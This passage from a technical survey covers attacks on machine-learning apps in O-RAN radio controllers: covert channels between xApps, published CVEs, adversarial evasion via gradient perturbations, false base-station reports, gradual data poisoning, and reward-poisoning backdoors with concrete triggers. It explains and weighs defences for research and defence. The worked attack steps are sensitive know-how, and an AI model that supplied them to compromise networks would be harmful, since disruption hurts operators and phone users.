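| O1 | TLS | Mutual TLS | NACM |
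| E2 | IPsec | IPsec | None listed |

A message can contain false information even if it is encrypted, integrity-protected and sent by an authenticated, authorised client. Encryption prevents anyone on the path from reading the message, and integrity protection detects changes made to it along the way. Authentication confirms that the other side holds the private key for its certificate, and authorisation confirms that the operator's system granted the client access to the service.

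Most of these rules require a product to "support" a protection, but the operator still has to switch it on and manage the certificates, which is harder when the equipment comes from several vendors. In a 2025 poll by the O-RAN ALLIANCE, operators listed mandatory support for TLS 1.3 and rules for multi-vendor certificate management among their security priorities.

### What encryption costs

An operator might leave encryption off for fear of slowing the near-real-time loop. Groen, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN*, tested this concern by adding IPsec, with several encryption algorithms, to E2 on Colosseum, a network emulator.

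Encryption added at most 50 microseconds of processing at any packet size, or 0.5% of the shortest near-real-time loop (10 milliseconds). It also made packets at least 57 bytes larger, and a 62-byte acknowledgement grew to 138 bytes.

Processing power limited throughput. As traffic increased, the load on the base station's processor rose until it could encrypt no faster. The maximum ranged from about 505 megabits per second with AES-CBC, the slowest algorithm, to 1,370 with AES-GCM, the fastest. Key length made almost no difference, so the paper recommends the longer 256-bit keys.

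Measurements by Groen and colleagues suggest that performance is a poor reason to leave E2 unencrypted. With 10 phones connected, E2 carried an average of only 3.5 megabits per second, which even the slowest algorithm could easily handle. The processing load could be more of a concern at the RIC, which has to decrypt traffic from every base station it serves, but they measured processor use only at the base station. They expect similar results for TLS because it uses the same algorithms, but they didn't test it.

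In the same paper, Groen and colleagues tested how false measurements affect an xApp's model. The model, trained by trial and error, divided radio resources among three classes of traffic and chose how to schedule each one. They added random noise to the measurements and compared the model's decisions before and after, over 200 runs at varying noise levels. Without a defence, more than 95% of the decisions changed.

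They then passed the measurements through an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and tends to remove outliers. This reduced the share of resource-division decisions that the attack changed to about 30%, but about 70% of the scheduling decisions still changed. The attack was evasion, because the model was already trained, though the paper calls it data poisoning.

The researchers added the noise directly to the model's inputs and didn't intercept any E2 traffic. IPsec would stop an outsider from altering the inputs on their way to the RIC, but it wouldn't stop a compromised base station or an xApp with permission to overwrite the shared database.

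### Flaws in open-source controllers

Written rules protect a network only if the software follows them. Researchers have found many problems in the near-real-time RIC from the O-RAN Software Community, a joint project of the O-RAN ALLIANCE and the Linux Foundation that writes the reference implementation. *Managing O-RAN Networks* (2024) described an urgent need for ways to verify xApps' identities, control their access to shared resources and trace what they did.

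Several of the flaws let an attacker crash part of the controller. Liang and Zhang describe two in the component that handles E2 connections. A crafted packet can crash it during decoding (catalogued as CVE-2023-40997), and malformed messages from an xApp can make it fail (CVE-2023-40998). The RIC then loses near-real-time control of its base stations. *Open RAN* (Salim and Lin) reports another message-handling flaw in the same software (CVE-2023-41628), along with insufficient access control. *Endless Subscriptions* (Klement, Brighente and colleagues, 2025) reports denial-of-service attacks through E2 subscriptions.

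Mutual TLS would reduce the number of programs that can send such messages. It wouldn't fix the code that mishandles them, so an xApp with a valid certificate could still trigger the crash.

Other flaws concern admission and access. *CVE-2024-34473* (2024), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a registration flaw. An attacker could register an xApp for a type of internal message that it shouldn't handle, and so disrupt other components. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* cites an audit of an earlier release that found passwords or keys written into the code and insecure default settings. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) cites a penetration test that found authentication flaws and weak access control in µONOS, another open-source RIC.

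*Covert Communication Channels in the O-RAN SC Near-Real Time RIC* (Balint, Thimmaraju and Schmid, 2026) shows how two xApps could get around isolation. The test used the RIC's J release, with one xApp that had access to sensitive data and another that didn't. Network rules blocked direct contact between them, but both could still send subscription requests to the RIC over an unsecured connection.

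A subscription request includes a return address for the RIC's reply and a number that the xApp chooses. The RIC never checked that the address belonged to the sender. One xApp could therefore hide two bytes of data in the number, give another xApp's address, and have the RIC deliver the data there. This channel carried about 17 bytes per second, enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in about two seconds.

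A second method was much faster, reaching about 68 kilobytes per second. The first xApp wrote data into the address field itself, and the second read it from a debugging page that listed the addresses. Larger messages overloaded the RIC until it couldn't recover. The slower method needs no special configuration, but this one works only if both xApps can open the debugging page, which Balint and colleagues consider unlikely in a network that isolates its apps.

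The proposed remedies are mutual TLS, which would make the return address unnecessary, and OAuth authorisation. ETSI already requires RICs to support both for such services (SEC-CTL-NEAR-RT-1 and -3), so the fault is in the software rather than the specification.

WG11 has fixed some problems in the specification. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* cites a WG11 study that found no authentication or authorisation for the RIC's databases, and the specification now requires both. It is unclear which of the software flaws the O-RAN Software Community has fixed, so operators that use this code should check their release against each entry in the catalogue. Commercial controllers may use different code, so these tests don't show how common such flaws are in live networks.

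### What the zero-trust analysis found missing

Katsis and colleagues compare O-RAN's rules with zero-trust principles. They divide safe software procurement into four checks: that the source code is trustworthy, that nothing interferes with building the program from it, that nobody alters the program during distribution, and that the buyer can verify what arrives. They find the O-RAN rules underdeveloped and describe WG11's plans for secure onboarding as proposals that aren't yet part of the standard.

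That last finding is partly out of date. ETSI's version 9.1 includes signature checks by the SMO and a second signature from the operator, and it extends both to rApps. These rules largely cover distribution and verification, and the first two checks remain mostly up to the supplier. In 2026, the O-RAN ALLIANCE listed supply-chain protection among the areas that still need more specifications.

Katsis and colleagues also object that the onboarding proposals don't define how to test an xApp's behaviour before someone signs it. They want checks to continue after admission, because an attacker could compromise an app months later. WG11 made some progress in 2025 by adding preset expiry times for authorisation decisions and strengthening the rules on least privilege, under which an app gets only the access its task requires. An expiry time forces the platform to decide again, but the quality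 of the new decision depends on the information available to the platform.

Dividing permissions finely is a harder problem. Katsis and colleagues want limits on which RIC an app may join, which base stations it may use, and which measurements and settings it may read or change on each one. The existing rules cover the first two reasonably well. For the third, ETSI gives the RAN function as an example of a scope, but a single function can include very different powers. For example, a traffic-steering xApp only needs to order handovers, but the O-RAN control service for doing so also lets it change how phones share radio resources and how often a phone's receiver sleeps.

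Listing every permitted setting by hand would be slow, since O-RAN specifications define hundreds of them. Katsis and colleagues suggest granting apps access by task instead. The task "collect performance metrics for a cell" would come with permission to read a few measurements, while configuring the service quality of one phone's data connection would come with access to 22 parameters. Larger tasks would contain smaller ones, and an app would receive access only to the part of this hierarchy it needs.

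Permissions would still go out of date as apps and specifications change, so the paper proposes software that works out the necessary permissions from machine-readable specifications. These are research ideas that operators can't yet buy as a standard feature.

### When an app passes every check

Suppose an attacker breaks into a supplier's build system and alters its traffic-steering xApp so that it sometimes sends phones to crowded cells. The supplier signs the altered package without noticing, much as SolarWinds did. The operator's scan for known vulnerabilities finds none. The RIC issues a certificate, the xApp receives permission to order handovers, and IPsec delivers its commands to the base station intact.

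Riggio points out that such an attack uses the platform's trust mechanisms, so the platform functions correctly throughout. A badly trained model can cause the same harm without an attacker. Signing the model file wouldn't help in either case if the fault was already there.

Narrow permissions confine the damage an app can do to certain base stations and settings. They can't prevent harm within the app's own task, because a traffic-steering xApp, for example, has to be able to move phones between cells. Riggio argues that anomaly detection can't reliably pick out an honest app that collects too much data, since all of its access is authorised.

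An operator can learn more from watching what an app does than from checking its credentials. The operator could use the existing subscription and control policies to start a new xApp on a few base stations, compare its handovers with those in neighbouring areas, and widen its access gradually. This would probably expose a badly trained model, but a backdoored one could pass if its trigger never appeared during the trial.

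## Altering the data a model reads in operation

Even a trustworthy, well-tested xApp bases its decisions on measurements from outside the app. An attacker who alters those measurements can change the decisions without touching the app or its model. This attack is called evasion. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of O-RAN data, distinguishes it from poisoning, which alters training data, but some researchers call both attacks poisoning.

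### What the RIC has to check

ETSI requires the near-real-time RIC to detect and defend against "content-related attacks" on A1, Y1 and E2 (REQ-SEC-NEAR-RT-7 to -9). Its notes list injection attacks and buffer overflows as the most common kinds. In an injection attack, the attacker hides a command in a data field and a program executes it. In a buffer overflow, a message is longer than the memory a program has set aside for it, and the excess overwrites other data in memory. Both exploit faults in the software that reads the message.

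The controls consist of a few simple checks.

| Interface | Control | What the RIC verifies |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | SEC-CTL-NEAR-RT-8 | Policies follow a set format, have valid values and arrive no faster than a set rate |
| Y1 | SEC-CTL-NEAR-RT-15 | Data has valid values and arrives no faster than a set rate |
| E2 | SEC-CTL-NEAR-RT-17 | Data has valid values and arrives no faster than a set rate |

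In ETSI's examples, a valid value is one within a predefined range. ETSI doesn't give the ranges, so vendors or operators have to choose them. The RIC must log every failed check, but the controls don't require it to discard the data.

The checks also do not cover some inputs. The A1 control covers only policies, although A1 also carries extra information for xApps. No control covers what an xApp writes to the shared database. ETSI's list of requirements for the non-real-time RIC contains no equivalent checks, even though this slower loop is the one operators are known to use commercially.

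These checks can catch a malfunctioning base station that reports impossible values, or one that floods the RIC with messages. They miss evasion attacks because those use ordinary values that arrive at the ordinary rate.

### How a small change flips a decision

During training, a program adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, L, a number that measures how wrong the output is. An attacker can do the reverse by leaving the weights alone and adjusting the inputs to increase the loss. The gradient, ∇L, shows how quickly the loss rises or falls as each input increases. The fast gradient sign method moves every input by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the loss:

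x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original set of inputs, x′ is the altered set, and the sign is +1 or −1 for each input. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer calculates the loss for that answer and moves the inputs in the opposite direction to reduce that loss.

Projected gradient descent repeats this with smaller steps. After each step, it recalculates the gradient and pulls back any input that has moved more than ε from its original value. A neural network's gradient changes as the inputs move, so several small steps usually do more damage than one large one. The smaller steps make no difference for a linear model, whose gradient always points the same way.

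Suppose a linear model uses ten measurements, each scaled to between 0 and 1, to decide whether to hand a phone over to another cell. It multiplies each measurement by a weight of size 0.4, some positive and some negative, and adds up the results and a constant. If the score is above zero, it hands the phone over. The score is now 0.15. With ε = 0.05, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one:

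change in score = 10 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.2

new score = 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05

The phone now stays where it is. A measurement of 0.62 has become 0.57 or 0.67, and any input that started between 0.05 and 0.95 is still in range. If the allowed range for signal strength spans 100 decibels, the change is 5 decibels, and a phone's signal could easily change that much when its owner walks behind a wall.

Random errors of the same size would rarely flip this decision, because they partly cancel out. If each input moved up or down by 0.05 at random, at least nine of the ten would have to move in the harmful direction to flip the decision. The chance of that is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. A model that stays accurate on noisy measurements may therefore still be easy to attack.

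The more inputs the model reads, the less the attacker has to change each one. With 100 inputs of the same kind, the attacker could shift the score by 0.2 with an ε of only 0.005. Narrowing the allowed ranges wouldn't help much, since they have to include every legitimate value.

### Where an attacker can change the input

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) points out that measurements pass through base stations, shared data layers, apps and management services before they affect a decision. An attacker needs a different kind of access to alter them at each point.

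| Where the change happens | What the attacker needs | Does encryption stop it? | What else could limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the E2 link | A position between the base station and the RIC | Yes, if the operator has switched on IPsec | – |
| In the shared database | An xApp with write access | No | Narrow write permissions |
| In the base station | Control of a central or distributed unit | No | Comparison with other cells |
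| At the phone | A modified phone or a radio transmitter | No | Models that tolerate small changes |

IPsec protects a report only as it travels from the base station to the RIC, so it can't stop an attacker from changing the report before it leaves or after it arrives.

### Altering the shared database

Most of the experiments assume a malicious xApp. Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, attacked an xApp that recognises radio interference. It used a ResNet18 image classifier to classify scalograms, pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and could use a malicious xApp to read and overwrite these pictures in the database.

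Before the attack, the model was 98.5% accurate on a public dataset with four classes of signal and 99.9% accurate on a second dataset, which the researchers generated in MATLAB to resemble 5G signals. Projected gradient descent with 20 steps reduced accuracy on the 5G data to zero at ε = 0.04. The one-step method reduced it only to about the level of random guessing, even at higher values of ε.

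Sapavath and colleagues also simulated the attack's effect on a network. When the xApp reported a "chirp", a type of interference that sweeps across frequencies, the base station changed how it encoded data. Under attack, the xApp often reported chirps wrongly, so the base station applied the wrong remedy. This lowered the network's average capacity and increased the number of lost bits. They didn't test a defence.

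In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) moved the experiment to real radio equipment, with one base station, one phone and a jammer. They built two versions of the interference xApp. One read spectrograms, which are also pictures of a signal, and the other read 15 consecutive sets of four ordinary measurements: signal quality, data rate, error rate and the coding scheme in use. The attacker again had full knowledge of the models, and the malicious xApp had access to the database.

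| Version | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Time for the whole control loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrograms | 98% | 0% | 545.7 ms |
| Measurements | 97.9% | 3.7% | 55.84 ms |

The attack made a jammed signal look clean, so the base station let the phone keep sending at the highest data rate instead of slowing it down. As a result, errors rose and throughput fell. The spectrogram model was easier to fool, which Chiejina and colleagues attribute to its larger input of 16,384 pixels, compared with 60 numbers for the other model. Their explanation fits the linear example, in which many tiny changes add up.

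Timing also mattered, because the malicious xApp had to alter each reading after it arrived and before the model used it. The one-step method reduced throughput slightly more than projected gradient descent did, probably because it was quicker.

*Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* analyses the same threat to traffic steering but contains no measurements. It argues that a malicious xApp is cheaper for an attacker than a fake base station or a jammer, and that database access alone could allow several attacks on a model. Its proposed defences include narrow access rights and software that learns how each xApp normally behaves. It also notes that any defence must fit within the RIC's one-second limit.

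### Training a model to resist

Chiejina and colleagues tested two defences, both of which change how the model learns. The better one in their tests was defensive distillation, which trains two models of the same design, a teacher and a student. A classifier gives each class i a raw score, zᵢ, and converts the scores to probabilities:

Pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

A higher temperature, T, makes the probabilities more even. For two classes with raw scores of 4 and 0, T = 1 gives about 98% and 2%, while T = 10 gives about 60% and 40%. The teacher learns at a high temperature. The student then learns from both the correct labels and the teacher's softened probabilities, which get nine times as much weight. The operator uses only the student, whose output should change less abruptly when the input changes, giving the attacker a weaker gradient to follow.

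Under attack, the distilled models were 96% accurate on spectrograms and 98.3% on measurements, close to their accuracy without an attack. The other defence, adversarial training, adds altered inputs with the correct labels to the training data. It made little difference to the spectrogram model and helped the measurement model somewhat. However, the altered training inputs used only ε = 0.02, while the attacks used values up to 0.1, so this was a weak version of the defence.

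Neither method slows down the finished model, since the extra work happens during training. However, a weaker gradient may only make it harder to find the input changes that cause a wrong decision, without making those changes less effective. Chiejina and colleagues left stronger attacks for later work, including the Carlini-Wagner attack, which its inventors used in 2017 to defeat defensive distillation on image classifiers.

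### Attacks without access to the model

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* tested how well keeping a model's design secret protects it, using the same kind of interference xApp on an over-the-air testbed. The malicious xApp had no access to the model, but it could read the model's inputs and decisions in the RIC. It used these to train a copy, then looked for input changes that fooled the copy, since these often fool the original too. The best copy, which used a network design called DenseNet, matched the original's decisions 99.6% of the time.

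Speed was the harder problem, because calculating a new change for each spectrogram took about 4 seconds with the DenseNet copy, and the attack would have missed 87.5% of them. A smaller copy took 1.4 seconds but would still have missed 64.5%. The researchers avoided this delay with a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker prepares in advance and adds to every input.

The table shows the accuracy of the original model under three versions of the attack, all based on the fast gradient sign method.

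| Attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New change for each input, copy with the original's design | 22.0% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| New change for each input, DenseNet copy | 87.2% | 39.8% | 22.1% |
| Universal pattern, DenseNet copy | 98.8% | 74.5% | 37.3% |

The researchers consider their attack about as good as one with full knowledge of the model. That comparison seems fairer for large changes than for small ones. At ε = 0.1, where Chiejina and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero, the universal pattern had almost no effect. Secrecy and a fast loop therefore help the defender, mainly by forcing the attacker to make larger changes, which are easier to notice.

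The universal pattern still worked in the live test. The xApp failed to recognise interference, the base station used a fixed data rate, and throughput fell. A similar attack succeeded against a version of the xApp that used ordinary measurements.

The paper also attacked an rApp that saves power by switching cells off when demand is low. The rApp read how much of each cell's capacity was in use, and its model was trained on 40 days of data from a city network. The attacker tried to make it choose one particular wrong action. With the most effective copy and ε = 0.5, this worked 68.8% of the time, and the rApp made some wrong decision 90% of the time. In an emulated network, the attack switched off two of six extra-capacity cells at peak hours. Their users moved to the cell that covered the same area, and throughput dropped sharply. A false report of light traffic would pass any range check,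 since cells are sometimes quiet.

#### The same defences against this attack

The researchers then repeated the attack on interference xApps protected by each of the two defences. They counted an attack as successful once the xApp's accuracy fell to 50%, the level of random guessing. The attacker had to increase the average change by only 0.05 to overcome distillation and 0.16 to overcome adversarial training. With an average change of 0.35, the attack succeeded even against adversarial training.

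This reverses the ranking that Chiejina and colleagues found, for two likely reasons. Distillation weakens the protected model's gradient, but an attacker with a copy uses the copy's gradient instead. The adversarial training was also much more thorough, with seven values of ε from 0.02 to 0.5. Adversarial training may look more effective here than it would in practice, because the defenders created their training examples with the same DenseNet copy that the attacker used, and a real operator wouldn't know which copy to prepare for.

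Thorough adversarial training takes a lot of computation. In this test it increased the training set from 1,500 examples to 12,000, and an operator would have to repeat the work each time it retrained the model. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026) warns that the training may require too much computation for some parts of the RAN, and that a model can adapt so closely to known attacks that it performs worse against new ones. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) examines the energy such defences use.

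*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* describes two alternatives. Smoothness regularisation penalises a model during training if its actions change a lot when its inputs change slightly. Certified robustness involves calculating the largest effect that any input change up to a given size could have. This is easy for the linear model above. With ε = 0.05, no change up to that size can shift the score by more than 0.2, so it can't reverse a decision with a margin above 0.2. An xApp could act on those decisions and leave the phone where it is when the margin is smaller. Such limits are much harder to calculate for a large neural network, and they don't protect against changes larger than ε.

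### False reports from a base station

A base station can falsify its own reports without access to the RIC. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) considers networks shared by several operators, where one operator may pay another for each phone it serves. This gives a dishonest operator a reason to attract phones that would get better service elsewhere.

One experiment connected the O-RAN Software Community's near-real-time RIC to a simulator with six cells and 50 moving phones. The attacker controlled one cell and knew how the network steered traffic, but had no access to the prediction model. The attacker trained a substitute model, used it to find false measurements that would make the cell's service look better, and reported them to the RIC. The cell received 248.5% more phones than in a run with honest reports, or about three and a half times as many.

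To detect this, the researchers used autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct data. One autoencoder per cell learns what that cell's reports normally look like over time. Another also takes in a summary of the other cells when reconstructing the cell's report. If the reconstruction is far from what the cell reported, the system marks the report as untrusted. Including the other cells makes false reports harder to hide, because a cell that sends them controls only its own numbers.

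The detector was 99.2% accurate, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.978. Even if only 1% of genuine reports set off an alarm, a RIC that checked one report a second from each of 100 cells would raise about one false alarm every second. Aizikovich and colleagues propose judging several reports together by majority vote, which reduces false alarms but takes longer to detect an attack.

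Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025), in *KPI Poisoning*, measured how waiting for more reports affects the detection of false data. They emulated three base stations and 50 phones for three hours, recording six measurements per phone every second. They then replaced some of the values with random ones, drawn from a distribution whose average and spread they had increased by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. A neural network detected between 62% and 99% of the false values, with the highest rates for large changes and long series of reports.

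Each check took 40 to 50 milliseconds. Alimohammadi and colleagues consider this well within the near-real-time limit of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. That is true of the slower loops, but the check takes longer than an entire 10-millisecond loop. It would almost double the 56-millisecond loop that Chiejina and colleagues measured, although the two groups used different computers. An operator could run the check alongside the xApp instead of before it, but a few bad decisions would then take effect before the alarm.

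Neither detector was tested against an attack designed to evade it. Alimohammadi and colleagues made random changes. The attack in *Rogue Cell* aimed to fool the prediction model, so the 99.2% doesn't show how well the detector would do against reports designed to fool both. Groen and colleagues tested an autoencoder against random noise, which also wasn't designed to evade detection. An attacker who knows about a detector can stay just below its threshold, though this usually means doing less damage.

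An attacker can also target the anomaly detector. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025), a malicious xApp replaces letters in stored signalling messages with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "e" for a Latin one. The message looks the same to a person, but a conventional machine-learning detector reads it as different text. The paper proposes large language models as more robust detectors. For this attack, a rule that rejects unexpected characters would probably take less computation and run faster.

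### Signals from phones and jammers

An attacker with only a phone or a transmitter has the least control over what the model reads, because the signal changes as it travels through the air and the base station processes it before the RIC receives any measurements.

Even so, some attacks of this kind have worked. *Rogue Cell* reports that Habler and colleagues showed that a phone could produce signals that caused errors in anomaly detection and service-quality prediction. *Rogue Cell* also describes attacks on a traffic-steering model in which direct changes to phone measurements reduced coverage by up to 50%, compared with up to 25% for jamming. The difference roughly indicates how much less effective an attack is when the attacker has to work through the radio channel. Adversarial training and a form of regularised training both made the model more robust.

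Outside users of the RIC's analytics could help such an attacker. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* cites an experiment in which an authenticated user of the Y1 interface passed live analytics to a jammer. The jammer transmitted only when it mattered, and did about as much damage as one that was always on while using much less energy. ETSI's Y1 check wouldn't prevent this, because it applies to data the RIC receives, not to what an authorised user does with the analytics.

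### How realistic the access is

The most common assumption is that the attacker can write to the shared database, and it is probably the easiest for an operator to rule out. Sapavath and colleagues used an ordinary web server in place of the RIC's database. Chiejina and colleagues used the same type of database as the open-source RIC, but with simplified versions of E2 and the messaging system. Both gave the malicious xApp access, so neither experiment shows whether a properly configured RIC would have blocked it. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* justifies the assumption with the WG11 finding that databases were unprotected, a problem that ETSI's newer rules address.

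An attacker would therefore need a mistake in the permissions or the software. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* argues that such mistakes are common in telecoms and cites a misconfiguration at Virgin Media O2 that exposed customers' locations. The operator cases it cites didn't involve a RIC, but it also cites an audit that found insecure default settings in the open-source RIC. If only the monitoring xApp could write measurements, another xApp would have to compromise the monitoring xApp or the platform to change them.

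Chiejina and colleagues call it "highly practical" for an attacker to have full knowledge of the model, which is hard to accept for a commercial product. The copying experiment makes this assumption less important, but copying the model requires an xApp that can read both its inputs and its decisions. Restricting read access would therefore also help.

The spectrogram results are the most dramatic, but they may apply to few networks. Chiejina and colleagues explain that under the O-RAN ALLIANCE's preferred division of the base station, the radio unit handles the lowest level of signal processing, so the near-real-time RIC mostly receives ordinary measurements. Their spectrogram xApp needs a different division. They also used a powerful jammer and left weaker interference for future work. The results for models that use ordinary measurements are a better guide to most networks, and the attacks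 made those models fail as well.

Taking over a base station is harder than getting an xApp admitted, unless the attacker already runs the station, as can happen when operators share a network. Aizikovich and colleagues give examples of shared networks in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. An operator's partners would probably notice if its cell suddenly served three times as many phones, so a real cheat would likely aim for a smaller increase. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026), which maps published experiments onto the architecture, found that most of them concern the RICs and xApps, while the base station's central and distributed units remain under-studied.

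The power-saving rApp is closest to what operators run today. Its slow loop gives an attacker plenty of time, and a false reading can affect a cell for minutes or hours. The defender also has more time, since a 50-millisecond check makes no practical difference to a decision based on 15-minute data. The operator could compare each cell's reported load with the traffic it actually carried before switching anything off.

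## Poisoning the data a model learns from

Data poisoning changes what a model learns, so its effect lasts until someone retrains the model on better data, whereas an evasion attack lasts only as long as the attacker keeps altering the inputs. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* warns that a poisoned model may stay in service for a long time without arousing suspicion, and may mislead the managers who use its output to plan the network.

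### Where training data comes from

Most training data starts as measurements at phones and base stations. These measurements reach the SMO over O1 and the near-real-time RIC over E2. According to *From Telemetry to Intelligence*, training usually takes place in the SMO because it has data from the whole network. The training host can receive data from both routes, as well as datasets from outside O-RAN.

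An attacker can alter the data at every stage. The table draws on the access that Habler and colleagues assign to each participant.

| Where | Who could alter the data | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Its owner, or someone who controls many infected phones | Measurements that depend on the phone's behaviour |
| Central or distributed unit | Anyone who has compromised it, or a dishonest operator in a shared network | Every report the unit sends over O1 or E2 |
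| Near-real-time RIC's database | An xApp with write access | Stored measurements that later become training data |
| Data lake and data host | An insider, an outside data supplier or the developer of the software | Raw records and the model inputs computed from them |
| Training host | An engineer, a labelling contractor or the supplier of the servers | The finished dataset and its labels |

Access control and encryption protect the lower rows of this table much better than the upper ones. For example, a compromised distributed unit might report 300 Mbit/s for a cell that carries 100. Because the unit is authenticated and authorised, the false number passes the interface protections and reaches the data lake unaltered. If the attacker uses infected phones instead, the base station is uncompromised and accurately reports the phones' misleading behaviour.

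The controls still limit the damage. A compromised base station can falsify data only about its own cells, while an intruder at the training host could change the data for the whole network.

### How false data changes a model

The simplest model of normal traffic is an average. Suppose a model learns from stored samples that a cell normally carries 100 Mbit/s. An attacker replaces 5% of the samples with a value of 300:

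learned mean = 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 300 = 110

An alarm set at 50% above normal would now go off at 165 Mbit/s instead of 150. The attacker could get the same result by replacing 20% of the samples with readings of 150 Mbit/s, which would look less strange but would require control of more data.

With a more complex model, the attacker has to work out which false samples do the most harm. Habler and colleagues describe this as two problems, one inside the other. The attacker looks for a set of poisoned samples, P, that makes the model as wrong as possible on some target inputs, T:

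choose P to maximise L(T, θ_P)

Here L is the loss, and θ_P is the model's weights after training on the genuine data and P. The weights change whenever the attacker adjusts P, so an exact solution requires retraining the model after each adjustment. An attacker who doesn't know the model can use a substitute trained on similar data for the calculation.

Changing labels can be simpler than changing measurements. A model that recognises interference learns from examples marked "clean" or "jammed", so an attacker who marks jammed signals as clean teaches it to ignore jamming. A range check won't detect this because the measurements are genuine. If software assigns the labels from thresholds, as in the O-RAN anomaly detector described earlier, changing one threshold would relabel every example near it.

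### Slow changes and false feedback

Models that keep learning give an attacker more time. Suppose the operator retrains the traffic model every week on that week's reports, and rejects any report more than 20% away from the current mean. A sudden jump to 300 would fail this check. An attacker who controls the distributed unit could instead raise all of the cell's reports by 2% a week. Each week's data passes and becomes the new normal. After 35 weeks the learned mean has doubled, although the cell still carries 100 Mbit/s:

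100 × 1.02³⁵ ≈ 200

Real traffic drifts the same way when people move into a new housing estate or switch to higher-quality video. A weekly change of 2% is also small compared with the difference between a weekday and a Sunday, so the numbers alone don't reveal an attack. A stricter limit would slow the attacker, but it would also reject genuine growth and leave the model out of date.

The attack works because the unit supplies all the data about its own cell. An attacker who controlled only 5% of the samples, each at the 20% limit, could never raise the mean above about 101, because the unaltered samples would keep lowering it.

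Some models also learn from the results of their own decisions, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE lists manipulation of this feedback as a separate threat (T-AIML-MS-02). For example, a traffic-steering model may judge a handover by the throughput the new cell reports afterwards. If a malicious cell overstates its throughput, the model learns that moving phones there works well and sends more phones to it. The cell then supplies a larger share of the next round of training data, which strengthens the effect.

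### Backdoors in a resource-sharing xApp

In reinforcement learning, a model observes the state of the network, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. By trial and error over many rounds, it learns which actions bring the highest total reward. An attacker can plant a backdoor by inserting a trigger into some observations and giving a harmful action a high reward whenever the trigger is present.

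*How to Poison an xApp* (Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues, 2025) introduces MalO-RAN, an open-source framework for testing such attacks. The paper's xApp divides a base station's 50 blocks of radio resources among three slices, or groups of users with different needs: mobile broadband, connected machines and low-latency services. It chooses among 21 possible divisions, and its reward depends on how much of the requested resources the slices receive. The attacker wanted it to cut the broadband slice to three blocks, the minimum, when the trigger appeared. A company could use such a backdoor against a competitor's customers.

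The xApp learned from 73 hours of measurements from seven base stations on the Colosseum emulator. Lacava and colleagues tried two triggers:

- **Plausible values:** 19 connected users and a power headroom of 15. Power headroom indicates how much more power a phone could transmit with.
- **Impossible values:** negative numbers for the data waiting to be sent, the throughput and the packet count.

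They also compared two existing ways to plant the backdoor. TrojDRL changes the reward by a fixed amount. SleeperNets adjusts the rewards after a training episode (a series of decisions) ends, based on what happened during it. The table shows how often the trigger produced the harmful action.

| Share of observations poisoned | SleeperNets, plausible trigger | SleeperNets, impossible trigger | TrojDRL, either trigger |
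|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% | Under 1% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 91.2% | Under 1% |
| 10% | 91.6% | 90.7% | Under 1% |
| 25% | 1.2% | 1.5% | Under 1% |

Adding more poison didn't always make the attack more effective. Lacava and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the collapse at 25%. The model may have learned to ignore the altered measurements because they no longer fitted the rewards. Or it may have started choosing the harmful action all the time, after which the attack stopped adding poison. A model that always starves one slice would perform so badly that no operator would deploy it.

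They then took an xApp poisoned using SleeperNets, with 10% poisoning and the plausible trigger, and ran it on a live emulated network with one base station and one phone. Before the attack, the xApp gave the broadband slice about 30 blocks. When the trigger appeared, about 21 seconds into the test, the allocation fell to three blocks and the phone's throughput dropped by an average of 87%. The xApp occasionally returned to a larger allocation because about one trigger in ten failed.

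The experiment didn't include any defences, but Lacava and colleagues suggest adversarial training, regularised training and anomaly detection. They also left out an autoencoder that an earlier version of the xApp used to compress its inputs, so that they could see the effect of each poisoned value. An xApp with an autoencoder might react differently.

#### What the attacker needs

In these tests the attacker ran the training, as a dishonest xApp supplier could. The 1% figure therefore doesn't show that a compromised base station could plant a backdoor by falsifying 1% of an operator's data. Lacava and colleagues left that weaker attacker for later work and consider it unlikely in O-RAN, which requires models to be trained offline before deployment. This reason isn't entirely convincing, because a compromised base station could have sent some of the network reports that make up an offline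 dataset.

To use a backdoor, the attacker must also get the trigger into the live measurements. Lacava and colleagues assume that the attacker alters E2 reports or the RIC's shared database, which IPsec and narrow write permissions would help prevent. An attacker might be able to introduce the plausible trigger without altering either, because phones report their own power headroom and anyone with enough phones can change the number of connected users. Nobody has tested this approach.

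ETSI's range check on E2 should catch the negative values but not the plausible ones. The training data contained no case with 19 users, and its power headroom was always 0 or 31, so software that compares live measurements with past ones might detect even the plausible trigger.

### Poisoning a model that many sites share

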